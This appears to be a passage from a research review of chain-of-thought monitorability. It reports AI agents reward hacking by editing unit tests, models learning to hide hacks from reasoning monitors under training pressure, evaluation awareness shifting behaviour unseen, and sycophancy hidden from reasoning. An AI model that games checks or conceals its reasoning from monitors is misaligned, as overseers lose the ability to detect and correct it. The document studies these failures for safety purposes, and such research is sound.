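METR (2025) describes an experiment in which a model had to solve a difficult science question while making its reasoning look as if it were about another subject, such as biology for a chemistry problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro could not evade the monitor without a significant loss of accuracy. METR extended the test to Claude and GPT models, which also struggled.

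Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their team's research at Google DeepMind seems to have moved the field away from the belief that chain of thought is often unfaithful. This is the team's impression of its own influence, and Shah co-authored the paper by Emmons and colleagues. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Nearly every step of a chemistry problem is about chemistry, so a model that needs those steps can hardly avoid mentioning the subject, but a motive or a bias may take up far less of the reasoning.

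### Necessary reasoning that omits an influence

Bürger and colleagues found that the second premise can fail. At Level 1 of their hierarchy, the reasoning is necessary for the answer, but the influence the monitor is looking for can operate without it.

Their measure compares how often an attribute must have influenced the answer with how often the reasoning uses it. Let p₁₁ be the probability that the model reasons its way to the target answer when the prompt includes the attribute, and p₀₁ the probability when the researchers delete the sentence containing it. If p₁₁ is the larger, then

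R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

is a lower bound on the share of target answers that the attribute influenced. The true share may be higher, because the attribute can also contribute to answers that the model would have reached without it. If π is the share of target answers whose reasoning uses the attribute, the monitorability score is

M = min(1, π/R).

A score below 1 means that the influence appears in the reasoning less often than it must have occurred.

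Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis in 50% of runs when it is given the patient's sex and in 40% when it isn't. R is then 0.2, so the patient's sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. If the reasoning uses the patient's sex in only 2% of the correct answers, M is 0.1.

This score has two versions. M₀ covers every case where the effect exceeds eight percentage points. M₁ covers only the subset of those cases where the model has less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without reasoning. In that subset, the model had no ready answer to rationalize, so rationalization can't explain a low M₁.

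They tested four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families, the largest with 31 billion parameters, and found failures in all four. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 sampled traces per condition, and repeated the sampling so that the traces used to select a case were not also used to score it. A judge model decided whether each trace used an attribute or merely repeated it, because models often restate all the patient's details before they start reasoning. The judge agreed with human labels 93–95% of the time. The main results are for Qwen3-8B:

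| Dataset | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid Disease | Choose among 10 conditions, given 22 attributes of a patient | M₀ and M₁ near zero for the patient's sex and for a field called "query on thyroxine" |
| DDXPlus Medical | Choose among 48 diseases, given age, sex and an interview | M₁ far below 1 for age and sex |
| Olympic Athletes | Choose among 14 sports, given eight attributes of an athlete | M₁ below 1 for the host city, but not statistically significant |
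| Hinted MCQA | Answer a multiple-choice question that comes with a suggested answer | M₀ below 1; M₁ undefined, because the model can give the suggested answer without reasoning |

In the thyroid task, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and the thyroxine field at least 24%, yet the reasoning almost never used either.

The researchers also tested whether the model added these influences in a final unwritten step. They took reasoning written without the attribute and found the earliest point at which the model's preferred answer stopped changing. They then inserted the attribute into the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed and made the model answer at once. If the influence worked separately from the reasoning, this should have shifted the answer by about the full effect. The shift was only about 7% of that for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field.

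Most of the influence therefore passed through the reasoning, which the researchers count as Level 2, even though the reasoning did not explicitly use the attribute. They do not establish how this happens. The patient's sex may make the model slightly more likely to dwell on certain laboratory values, which would change the balance of the reasoning while each sentence still looked reasonable.

How much this undermines the necessity argument depends on what kind of conduct a monitor is looking for. Copying a model's weights to an outside server would probably take many consecutive steps devoted to the plan. This is Level 3, where Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work, and which they think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested. A bias, a motive or a suspicion of being tested could act more like the patient's sex, influencing a decision that the model explains on other grounds.

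Nobody has yet measured the level of necessity for dangerous misconduct. The thyroid and Olympic tasks are harmless stand-ins, and the models are small by current standards. A model could also get a perfect score by describing every attribute as influential. The expectation about Level 3 excludes models that can closely control what they write, models with illegible reasoning, and models that developers have trained directly against a monitor.

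### Acting on an unwritten belief

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is hard to study when the model doesn't write about it. UK AISI therefore used a model that reveals this suspicion in its code. Tim Hua and colleagues had trained the model on documents claiming that evaluators prefer Python code with type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program handles. Extra type hints therefore show that the model is acting on a belief that it is being evaluated, even if its reasoning doesn't mention that belief.

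With reasoning switched on, the model used type hints in about 70% of its answers when it was told it was being evaluated, compared with about 12% when it was told it was deployed. Nearly all of the increase came in answers where the model also mentioned being evaluated, so a CoT monitor would have missed very little. When the model was told to answer without reasoning, these mentions almost disappeared, but it still used type hints about 25% of the time. UK AISI estimates that about 15 of those 25 percentage points came from awareness of being evaluated that the model didn't write down, and the rest from other causes.

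The researcher also took answers that had come with a remark about evaluation and regenerated each one, up to 20 times, until the remark was gone. About half of the new answers still contained type hints. This rate was higher than when the model did not reason at all, so unwritten awareness alone can't easily explain it. UK AISI suggests that the reasoning can convey the awareness without mentioning it, such as through a thought about professional coding standards. If so, the removal experiments by Knecht and colleagues may understate the effect of suspicion.

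The reassuring half of the result may not carry over to other models. UK AISI describes the work as a quick experiment, mostly on one model, and small changes in the prompt's wording changed the results considerably. The prompts also explicitly announced the evaluation, and the training documents may have made the subject more salient. A real test gives subtler cues, which could affect a model's behavior without the model remarking on them. The method still has a clear advantage over counting remarks in ordinary transcripts, because it measures the belief's effect independently of what the model writes.

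### Answers that don't follow from the reasoning

In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether the answers in safety evaluations followed from the reasoning before them. The check needs only the transcript, because it doesn't assess whether an answer is correct or whether the reasoning reflects the model's computation.

The share of inconsistent transcripts ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the model and the evaluation. On open-ended moral questions, it was about 1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for gpt-oss-120b. Rates were generally higher on multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation. On those about which stage of a model's development a text came from, the rates were 15% for DeepSeek, 26% for Gemini and 7% for gpt-oss-120b. The 0% comes from a blackmail and sabotage evaluation with only one sample per model,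 which is too few to estimate a rate.

In most of these cases, the reasoning was missing or too thin to explain the answer. Few involved a model that reasoned its way to one answer and gave another. DeepSeek, for example, produced an empty trace when it answered a yes-or-no question about its own abilities. On an easy question, that more likely means the model needed no reasoning than that it hid some. Gemini's high rate is harder to interpret because its interface returns only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out steps that were in the full version.

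Some flagged answers appeared to reverse the model's reasoning. According to Gemini's summary, a snippet of software build files came from an evaluation, but the model then chose "pretraining". Other flags are doubtful. When reasoning about whether to speed up drilling that might kill unknown organisms, gpt-oss-120b considered offering general advice, then settled on "a brief refusal". It gave one, but the judge called the answer inconsistent because it lacked the general advice.

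Santano tested the judge on 60 transcripts, many of which she had altered to create a mismatch. Its overall precision was 96% and its recall 71%, but it correctly identified none of the five cases in which the reasoning contradicted itself. The true rates could therefore be higher than the reported ones, or lower if doubtful flags are common. Even a low rate would not show that the reasoning produced the answers, because a rationalization usually agrees with the answer it defends.

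### What developers report about their newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the model's fall in monitorability to shorter chains of thought. These often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and more of Astra's chains are empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap in monitorability between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. OpenAI produced these results itself, using largely the same suite of tests as for its December 2025 results.

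OpenAI changed the prompt in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health queries involving a patient's opinion. The change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning still gave a rationale that looked independent of it. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pattern in their thyroid task, so it is not confined to small models. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organization, while Sol described it as a way to bypass the constraint.

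Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol. Some of that gain reflects more disclosure in Astra's final answers, which cited the opinion more often in the patient-opinion queries, even though its reasoning disclosed less. In another test, Astra was easier to catch only because it hid confidential figures less skilfully. Monitors that read everything, including the reasoning, still did worse with Astra overall.

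Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. Researchers express this as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. OpenAI and UK AISI also measured how well the models can control their reasoning, for example by telling them to avoid certain words or to write only in lowercase.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Measured by |
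|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without reasoning, in mathematics | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | UK AISI |
| Reasoning that follows such instructions, in traces of 750–1,250 tokens | 60.9% | 16.1% | OpenAI |
| Reasoning that follows such instructions, in a separate test | 93% | 48% | UK AISI |

UK AISI's results come from outside OpenAI, although they appear in OpenAI's system card. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the time horizon. It makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

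*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside analysis of a wider range of tasks, estimates Astra's time horizon without reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. To offset these, the researchers added 10 imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on them. Without this addition, the estimate rises to two and a half hours. If they instead leave out the benchmarks Astra has mastered, it falls to nine minutes. The improvement over GPT-5.5 is much clearer than its size. For example, on 97 open-ended problems about strategic scheming, Astra scored 85% without reasoning, while GPT-5.5 scored 36%.

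These results weaken the first premise of the necessity argument, since a model that can complete a task silently doesn't have to write anything about it. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, but the short and empty traces suggest that the model already uses this ability when reasoning is on. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model not to think about the question. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and its answer was correct.

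Some evidence suggests that the argument still holds for harder tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text. It also reports that Astra respects safety and security restrictions better than Sol and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the monitor that raised those flags read the reasoning, some of the decline could be because Astra's reasoning discloses less.

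Press reports suggest that Astra's architecture may explain its ability to work without written reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, the reports described the model as a "looped transformer", a design that lets a network do more reasoning internally while keeping a written chain of thought. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The company says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but that statement does not cover the model's ability to work without written reasoning.

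Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reported smaller changes, again from their own tests. Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors but describes its reasoning as "free of spontaneous obfuscation" (quoted in Davies and Bearman). It also finds that Argon controls its reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro when their traces are of similar length. However, Google DeepMind does not systematically publish faithfulness tests in its safety reports, so readers learn more about whether Argon's reasoning is legible than whether it is complete.

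Anthropic has raised concerns about monitorability, particularly for its most powerful models, the Mythos class. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its chain of thought slightly better than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Anthropic's automated audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though scores have improved in its more powerful models.

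## Why penalising the reasoning can hide misconduct instead of removing it

A model can leave things that influenced its output out of its reasoning even when nobody has trained it to, but training can also cause these omissions. A developer whose CoT monitor catches reward hacking may lower the reward whenever the monitor flags a run, hoping to reduce the hacking. In experiments so far, this training has led to fewer flags, but much of the hacking has continued undetected by the monitor.

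### The obfuscation argument

The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. The penalty depends on what the monitor flags in the reasoning, not on what the model does.
2. A model can keep doing the same thing while writing something different about it.
3. The task reward still pays more for the misconduct than for honest work.

Training reinforces whatever raises the total reward, so it can lower the penalty by changing what the model writes in its reasoning without changing what it does. This is called obfuscation, and it doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone. If the monitor happens to pass the reasoning in a few runs where the model hacks the reward, those runs score higher than the other hacked runs, and training makes them more common.

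The reward can be written as

R = R_task − λ·flag(Z),

where Z is the reasoning, flag(Z) is 1 if the monitor flags it and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The output affects only R_task. Honest work and a hack therefore incur the same penalty if the monitor passes the reasoning in both cases.

### A worked example

In an invented example with λ = 1, honest work solves the task 30% of the time and the monitor never flags it. A hack always passes the tests. The monitor flags 95% of hacks that the model describes openly and 5% of those it doesn't mention. Leaving the hack out of the reasoning lowers the model's performance by c, perhaps because it needs to write down some of the steps.

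| Strategy | Task reward | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Open hack | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Undisclosed hack | 1 − c | 0.05 | 0.95 − c |

The penalty makes open hacking worth less than honest work, as the developer wanted. But undisclosed hacking is still worth more than honest work unless c exceeds 0.65.

A larger penalty helps little. If c is zero, λ has to exceed 14 for honest work to earn more reward than the undisclosed hack, and that assumes the monitor never flags honest runs. If it also flags 5% of honest runs, no value of λ is large enough, because the penalty then lowers the average reward for honest work and for the undisclosed hack by the same amount.

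The order in which training finds these strategies also matters. Suppose c is 0.10 and the model starts with 60% open hacks, 39% honest work and 1% undisclosed hacks. Each round of training multiplies a strategy's share by e^(4R), where R is its average reward, and then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 39% | 56% | 30% | 5% |
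| Open hacks | 60% | 31% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed hacks | 1% | 13% | 63% | 95% |
| All hacks | 61% | 44% | 70% | 95% |
| Runs that the monitor flags | 57% | 31% | 9% | 5% |

In the first round, the penalty reduces hacking and increases honest work. After that, hacking increases while the flags keep falling, so a developer who sees only the flags cannot tell that training should have stopped after the first round.

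Repairing the task reward changes the result. If better tests catch every hack, an open hack earns −0.95, an undisclosed one earns at most −0.05, and honest work still earns 0.30, so honest work earns the most whatever the model writes in its reasoning. The tests don't have to catch every hack, though. With c at zero, honest work earns the most once they catch more than 65%. Without any monitor penalty, that threshold would be 70%, so the penalty lowers it by only five percentage points, and the penalty is also what makes hiding a hack worthwhile.

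### OpenAI's training experiment

Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced agent than the one whose exit(0) and SkipTest hacks they had monitored. The agent was given a small codebase with some failing unit tests and earned reward by making all the tests pass. The prompt told it not to change the tests or the testing framework, but the researchers deliberately left both editable. They counted a run as cheating if every test passed at the end but at least one failed after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This check misses other hacks, such as hard-coded results, so the true rate of hacking could be higher.

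GPT-4o again served as the monitor, but it read only the reasoning and not the actions. The researchers compared a baseline agent, rewarded only for passing the tests, with an agent that also had to avoid triggering the monitor. For a run that passes the tests, the second agent's reward equals the formula above with λ = 1.

| | Baseline agent | Agent under CoT pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | Fewer | More, throughout training |
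| Hacking | Increased steadily | Lower than the baseline, but still substantial |
| Monitor recall | Close to 1.0 by halfway through training | Fell to near zero |

Baker and colleagues plot the hacking rates without giving exact figures, but according to OpenAI's summary of the study, the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour. The researchers never updated the monitor, so the baseline's high recall partly reflects a change in the agent, which became more open about its hacking during training.

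The researchers also tried using the monitor as a filter after training, sampling up to 32 solutions until it accepted one. Early in training, the agent under pressure produced more honest solutions than the baseline and hacked no more often, which Baker and colleagues call a strict improvement. About a quarter of the way through training, hacks began to rise quickly among the pressured agent's accepted solutions, while the baseline's stayed low.

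The pressured agent hacked less than the baseline when neither was filtered. After that point, filtering made the baseline the safer of the two, because it removed the baseline's open hacks but almost nothing from the pressured agent's runs. Filtering required many attempts, though, and by the middle of training the baseline often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 tries. A filter also lets through whatever the monitor misses, so it works only while hacks remain visible in the reasoning.

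### How far the premises hold

A monitor that read the code would probably have caught many of these hacks, since the agent was openly editing tests. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple could succeed only because the monitor did not see the actions. If the penalty also depended on the output, the agent might not be able to avoid it just by rewriting its reasoning. But when GPT-4o read only the actions in the earlier training run, it missed 40% of the hacks. A penalty on both reasoning and output would also train the model's outputs, which could favour hacks that are harder to spot in code.

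As in the necessity argument, whether a model can change its description without changing its conduct depends on how much it needs the written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues measured something close to c. In their experiment, a model solved simple equations while a monitor predicted from its reasoning whether the answer would be right. The model earned extra reward when the monitor wrongly predicted failure. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to make the monitor predict failure nearly every time, but its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. A 7-billion-parameter model fooled the monitor almost completely without the same loss of accuracy. When the researchers revised the monitor's prompt, the larger model took much longer to fool it but eventually did so in 90% of cases.

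This is a toy task, and the monitor was predicting mistakes instead of misconduct. The result still suggests that c shrinks as models improve, so a penalty that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor. GPT-6 Astra's ability to do half-hour mathematics tasks without written reasoning suggests the same.

The premise about the task reward has the clearest test, because Anwar and colleagues could repair the flawed rewards in their Python, mathematics and Lean tasks. Each table cell gives the hacking rate at the end of training, then the monitor's accuracy.

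| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed task reward | 96%, 92% | 99%, 32% | 85%, 16% |
| Flawed task reward and monitor penalty | 72%, 28% | 97%, 6% | 98%, 1% |
| Repaired task reward | 7%, 92% | 3%, 90% | 7%, 79% |

The monitor penalty reduced hacking moderately in Python and hardly at all in mathematics, and it made hacking more common in Lean. With the penalty, the monitor was wrong most of the time in all three tasks. The Python run went through the same stages as the worked example. Hacking fell for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned once the model could evade the monitor. Repairing the reward without penalising the reasoning nearly eliminated hacking and kept the monitor accurate.

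Some of these accuracies overstate how well the monitor worked. In the top row, 96% of the Python runs were hacks, so a monitor that flagged every run would have been 96% accurate. In mathematics and Lean, accuracy was already low under the flawed task reward alone, so the penalty was not the only cause of the monitor's errors.

Whether penalising the reasoning leads to obfuscation seems to depend on whether the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues in which reasoning became obfuscated when the two conflicted. They don't conflict if the output reward already favours honest work. But developers are most tempted to penalise the reasoning when they can't fix the output reward, often because they don't know what is wrong with it.

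### The dispute over a ban

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues that if an AI produces an output X by some method M, and people inspect M with a technique T, developers should train only on X, never on M or T. The rule covers every interpretability technique, including reading the chain of thought. Thezvi's reason is that people use T to find out when a model is misbehaving, and training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

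The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed this view in 2022, before the OpenAI experiment. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he wrote that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. According to thezvi, a little pressure mostly makes thoughts more aligned, because misbehaving less is easier to learn than fooling the monitor. This corresponds to the round in the worked example when undisclosed hacks are still rare.

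OpenAI's advice is narrower, strongly recommending against applying "strong" supervision directly to the chains of thought of frontier reasoning models and urging "extreme caution" even with light supervision. Baker and colleagues allow exceptions, such as supervising only part of the reasoning, and hope that future research will find safe ways to optimize it. They have a reason not to rule out light supervision, because in their own experiments it made the agent more capable without increasing hacking.

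The two positions differ mainly on whether a developer can tell when to stop training. Baker and colleagues could see when obfuscation began because they had built the loophole and could count how often the agent used it. They write that with a similar measure for every environment, they could stop training early and get a better, equally safe model. No such measure exists for hacks nobody has anticipated. Planted loopholes could provide a warning, but only if obfuscation appears there at about the same time as elsewhere, which Baker and colleagues regard as an open question.

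People also disagree about what counts as training on the reasoning. In thezvi's view, any use of the monitor's findings that affects a model applies some of the forbidden pressure. On a strict reading, this rules out repairing training environments after the monitor flags hacks in them, as OpenAI did. Baker and colleagues accept that such repairs select very slightly for hacks the monitor misses, because those loopholes stay open, but they have found no evidence of an effect so far.

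Repairing the environment is still a much safer response to a flag than penalising the run. Once the developer closes a loophole, exploiting it earns nothing, whether or not the model writes about it, whereas a penalty lowers the reward only for runs that disclose the exploit. A ban strict enough to forbid repairs would stop developers from acting on the monitor's flags and rule out the best remedy in the experiments by Anwar and colleagues.

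Even the milder form of a ban adds to the monitorability tax, which is what a developer gives up in performance or running costs to keep reasoning useful to monitors. This tax includes the early gains from CoT pressure and the savings from training a model to write less. Developers can meet some other goals without shaping the reasoning, with little sacrifice. For example, a company that doesn't want to show users raw reasoning can have a separate model write a summary, so the original doesn't have to meet the standards for published text.

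It is unclear whether companies will accept the extra expense of keeping models' reasoning readable. thezvi expects a high expense to be worthwhile on purely commercial grounds, since a customer with an important task might pay several times as much for a 10% gain in reliability. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom thezvi quotes, predicts that companies will find more efficient forms of reasoning that people can't read, and that competition will push most of them to adopt these unless they coordinate.

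Even if every developer obeyed a ban on training against the reasoning, the reasoning might still be uninformative. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, also quoted by thezvi, agrees that it is probably better not to optimize against chains of thought, but warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of them. Restraint is still worthwhile because it preserves evidence that exists now, even if a future model might withhold it.

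### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

A ban on all training of the reasoning would also rule out methods meant to make it more informative, such as the mutual-information objective that Anwar and colleagues developed from their theoretical work. This objective rewards reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict, and it does not require labels identifying which outputs are hacks.

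For each prompt, the model makes 16 attempts, each with its own reasoning z and output o. The score for attempt i is

Î = log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log [average of π(o_i | x, z_k) over all 16 attempts],

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the output. The first term measures how likely the output is after its own reasoning, and the second how likely it is after a typical attempt's reasoning. The researchers then divide by the length of the output, multiply by a constant and cap the result before adding it to the reward.

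Suppose a program has a probability of 0.80 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15 traces. The average across all 16 is about 0.097, so the score is log(0.80/0.097), or about 2.1, before the adjustment for length. If the program were equally likely after all 16 traces, the score would be zero. A hack will tend to score low if the reasoning before it shows no sign of it, because that reasoning makes the hack no more likely than the other traces do.

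In the worked example, a bonus of m for informative reasoning raises the reward for honest work to 0.30 + m and for an open hack to 0.05 + m, while an undisclosed hack still earns 0.95 − c. The monitor penalty keeps honest work ahead of open hacking, and the bonus puts it ahead of undisclosed hacking if m exceeds 0.65 − c. Without the penalty, the open hack would earn 1 + m, the highest reward of the three. The bonus alone can therefore make hacking more visible, but it does not make honest work the best-rewarded strategy.

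When Anwar and colleagues added this objective to the flawed task reward and the monitor penalty, hacking fell to 12% in Python, 1% in mathematics and 26% in Lean, with monitor accuracy of 89%, 94% and 51% respectively. Repairing the task reward produced more honest solutions in all three tasks, so the objective is most useful where a repair isn't possible. The objective worked least well in Lean, which is the most realistic example of such a case because there is no easy and fully reliable way to check whether a formal statement means the same as the original.

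A model could game the objective by copying its output into its reasoning. In Lean, 53% of the traces contained the complete output, but removing the copied passages did not make the monitor less accurate. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with prompts that explained the scoring, one of which described how to exploit it. Under the less detailed prompt, 55% of traces stated the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. A judge model found explicit attempts at gaming in only about 1% of runs under either prompt, and the average score barely changed.

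The more serious weakness is that the score uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning in a private code that the model can use but the monitor can't interpret would score well. In one of five runs on the equation task, the monitor could not interpret the final model's reasoning, which had the highest mutual information of any run. That model also became very bad at the task, so the run points to a risk more than it demonstrates a working way to evade the monitor. In three other runs, the model still partly fooled the monitor, and in the fifth it stopped trying to. Computing the score with a different model's probabilities might discourage private codes, but Anwar and colleagues have not tested this.

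### Restoring reasoning after it has degraded

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) turned the objective into a separate final stage of training. This stage uses neither a task reward nor a monitor's verdicts, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. It concentrates on the less informative traces by giving no extra credit for differences among the best quarter. A constraint also limits how much the model can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, which discourages it from giving old words a private new meaning.

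They started with a Python model that had learned to hack under monitor pressure and applied the new stage with and without the constraint.

| | Before | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Honest solutions | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Hacks that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other runs | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

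Without the constraint, the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining hacks, but more than two-thirds of the programs failed without hacking. With the constraint, undetected hacks per 1,000 runs fell from about 850 to about 170, mostly because the model hacked less rather than because the monitor caught more. The monitor still missed over 60% of the hacks.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways such training can work. In revelation, the model behaves as before and discloses in its reasoning what it is doing. In replacement, both the reasoning and the behaviour change. The objective favours neither, so a developer can't assume that the training will expose an existing problem. It may remove the problem instead, which is good for users but leaves less evidence about what the original training taught the model.

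The same method can be used to roughly estimate part of the monitorability tax. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning, which lowered its monitorability score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on hard science questions. Their method then recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss while keeping 73% of the reduction. These scores combine legibility and coverage, so they don't measure how much misconduct a monitor would catch.

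### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning for what it reveals about the model's behaviour on a different input. Their main experiments use pairs of questions that are identical except that one contains a cue, such as a user's opinion or a supposed answer key. The training has four steps:

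1. The model answers both versions.
2. A second language model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what the model answered without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its own reasoning to state how the cue influenced it. It has up to 10 attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
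4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The method doesn't penalise a model for following the cue. In one example, a user asks whether eating a spouse's doughnut was wrong and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and gave reasons that left out the user's opinion. After training, it gave the same answer, but its sycophancy was now visible in its reasoning, where it judged that the act was probably wrong and wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

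Monitors became much better at detecting the influence of cues. On four datasets, their g-mean (the square root of the g-mean² in OpenAI's suite) rose by 31 to 48 percentage points. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false alarm rate below 3%. Monitors that saw only the answers did about as well as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. The training worked far better than asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt, and it usually lowered task accuracy by only one or two points.

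With the rewriting step, the monitor's score reached 78% after two hours of training, while reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten hours. Rewriting also led to a higher score on cues that the model had not seen in training, 81% compared with about 67%. Reinforcement learning without rewriting made the reasoning about a third longer, whereas rewriting let the model disclose more while leaving the length almost unchanged.

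The gains were smaller on other kinds of input. When the second question was a more general variation, such as the same question about a different substance, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, that rise came from changes in the model's answers, not from its reasoning. After training, the monitor's score rose only from 53% to 57% for cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect, but from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one. Hase and Potts add that their cues are artificial and don't represent any specific threat.

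### Does rewarding disclosure escape the argument?

A penalty on bad content gives an openly described hack a lower reward than a hidden one. A reward for disclosure does the opposite, because a model that hacks receives it only if it reveals the hack. Anwar and colleagues tested the simplest version by adding a reward of 1 when the monitor's verdict was correct and −1 when it was wrong. This term gives the same reward to an honest solution that the monitor passes and a hack that it flags. Combined with the monitor penalty, it reduced hacking to 5% in Python, 1% in mathematics and 6% in Lean. But it requires the true label for every run, and a developer who has those labels could use them to fix the task reward.

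The mutual-information objective and counterfactual simulation training avoid this problem by comparing the reasoning with the model's own behaviour, without judging whether that behaviour is good. On their own, they give the model no reason to hide a hack, so the original obfuscation argument does not apply to them. However, they leave the reward for hacking in place. If a developer later penalises what the model discloses, the model again has an incentive to hide it, and the result depends on whether the reward for disclosure outweighs the penalty. Developers can avoid most of this conflict by using the disclosures to fix the task.

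The more general problem remains that training improves whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what the developer wants. A model might learn a private code that predicts its outputs well, or a stock admission that scores well with the simulator. Hase and Potts guard against false admissions by rewarding the model for not claiming that a cue influenced its answer when the answer would have been the same without it. This makes the disclosure accurate about what the model would do, but the disclosure may still play no part in producing the answer.

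These methods also reward only some kinds of disclosure. Mutual information with the output gives a model no credit for mentioning that it suspects a test if the suspicion doesn't affect its answer. Counterfactual simulation could in principle reward mentioning the suspicion if it would change the model's answer to another version of the prompt. For example, a developer could pair a request that looks like a test with the same request in an ordinary setting. Hase and Potts worked with suggested answers, and the weak results on cues against an option are a reason not to assume that the training would carry over to suspicions of being tested.

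## How training reaches the reasoning indirectly

Training a model's outputs can change its reasoning even when the reward depends only on the outputs, because the same model writes both. This effect is called feedback spillover. Korbak and colleagues value the chain of thought partly because it may contain things that training discourages in outputs, such as an intent to misbehave, but spillover can make these less likely to appear in the reasoning too. Developers have also exposed reasoning to their graders by mistake, which puts direct training pressure on it.

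### Two routes from the output to the reasoning

Feedback spillover has two proposed mechanisms. In parametric spillover, a habit the model learns in its outputs carries over to its reasoning because the same weights produce both. In conditional spillover, the model's reasoning influences the output that follows it, so some reasoning leads to penalised outputs more often, and training discourages that reasoning.

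In an invented example of conditional spillover, an agent copies the answer to a task from a file it was not supposed to use. It always earns one point for the right answer and loses one point if its final report mentions the file. The report mentions the file in 60% of runs where the reasoning mentions it, and in 10% of runs where the reasoning does not. Runs whose reasoning mentions the file therefore earn 0.4 points on average and the others 0.9, so training favours reasoning that omits the file, even though the grader never reads the reasoning.

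Suppose the report mentions the file equally often after both kinds of reasoning. Both kinds of reasoning then earn the same average reward, so the conditional route disappears. But training still teaches the model not to write about the file in its reports, and the model may stop writing about it in its reasoning too, an effect called parametric spillover.

The mathematics of the training update shows where each route enters. Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning and o the output, and let the reward be R_task(o) + R_out(o), where R_out is the penalty on the output. A basic policy-gradient method changes the model's weights after each run in the direction

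(R_task + R_out) · [∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(o | x, z)].

Moving the weights along the first gradient makes this reasoning more likely, and moving them along the second makes this output more likely given that reasoning. Multiplying out the brackets gives the term R_out · ∇log π(z | x), which is conditional spillover because it adjusts the reasoning according to the penalty on the output. The term R_out · ∇log π(o | x, z) directly adjusts only the output's probability, but it changes weights that also produce the reasoning, which allows parametric spillover.

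Any training that changes outputs can affect the reasoning by either route. This includes consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way on inputs that differ only in an irrelevant cue.

### Experiments with penalised outputs

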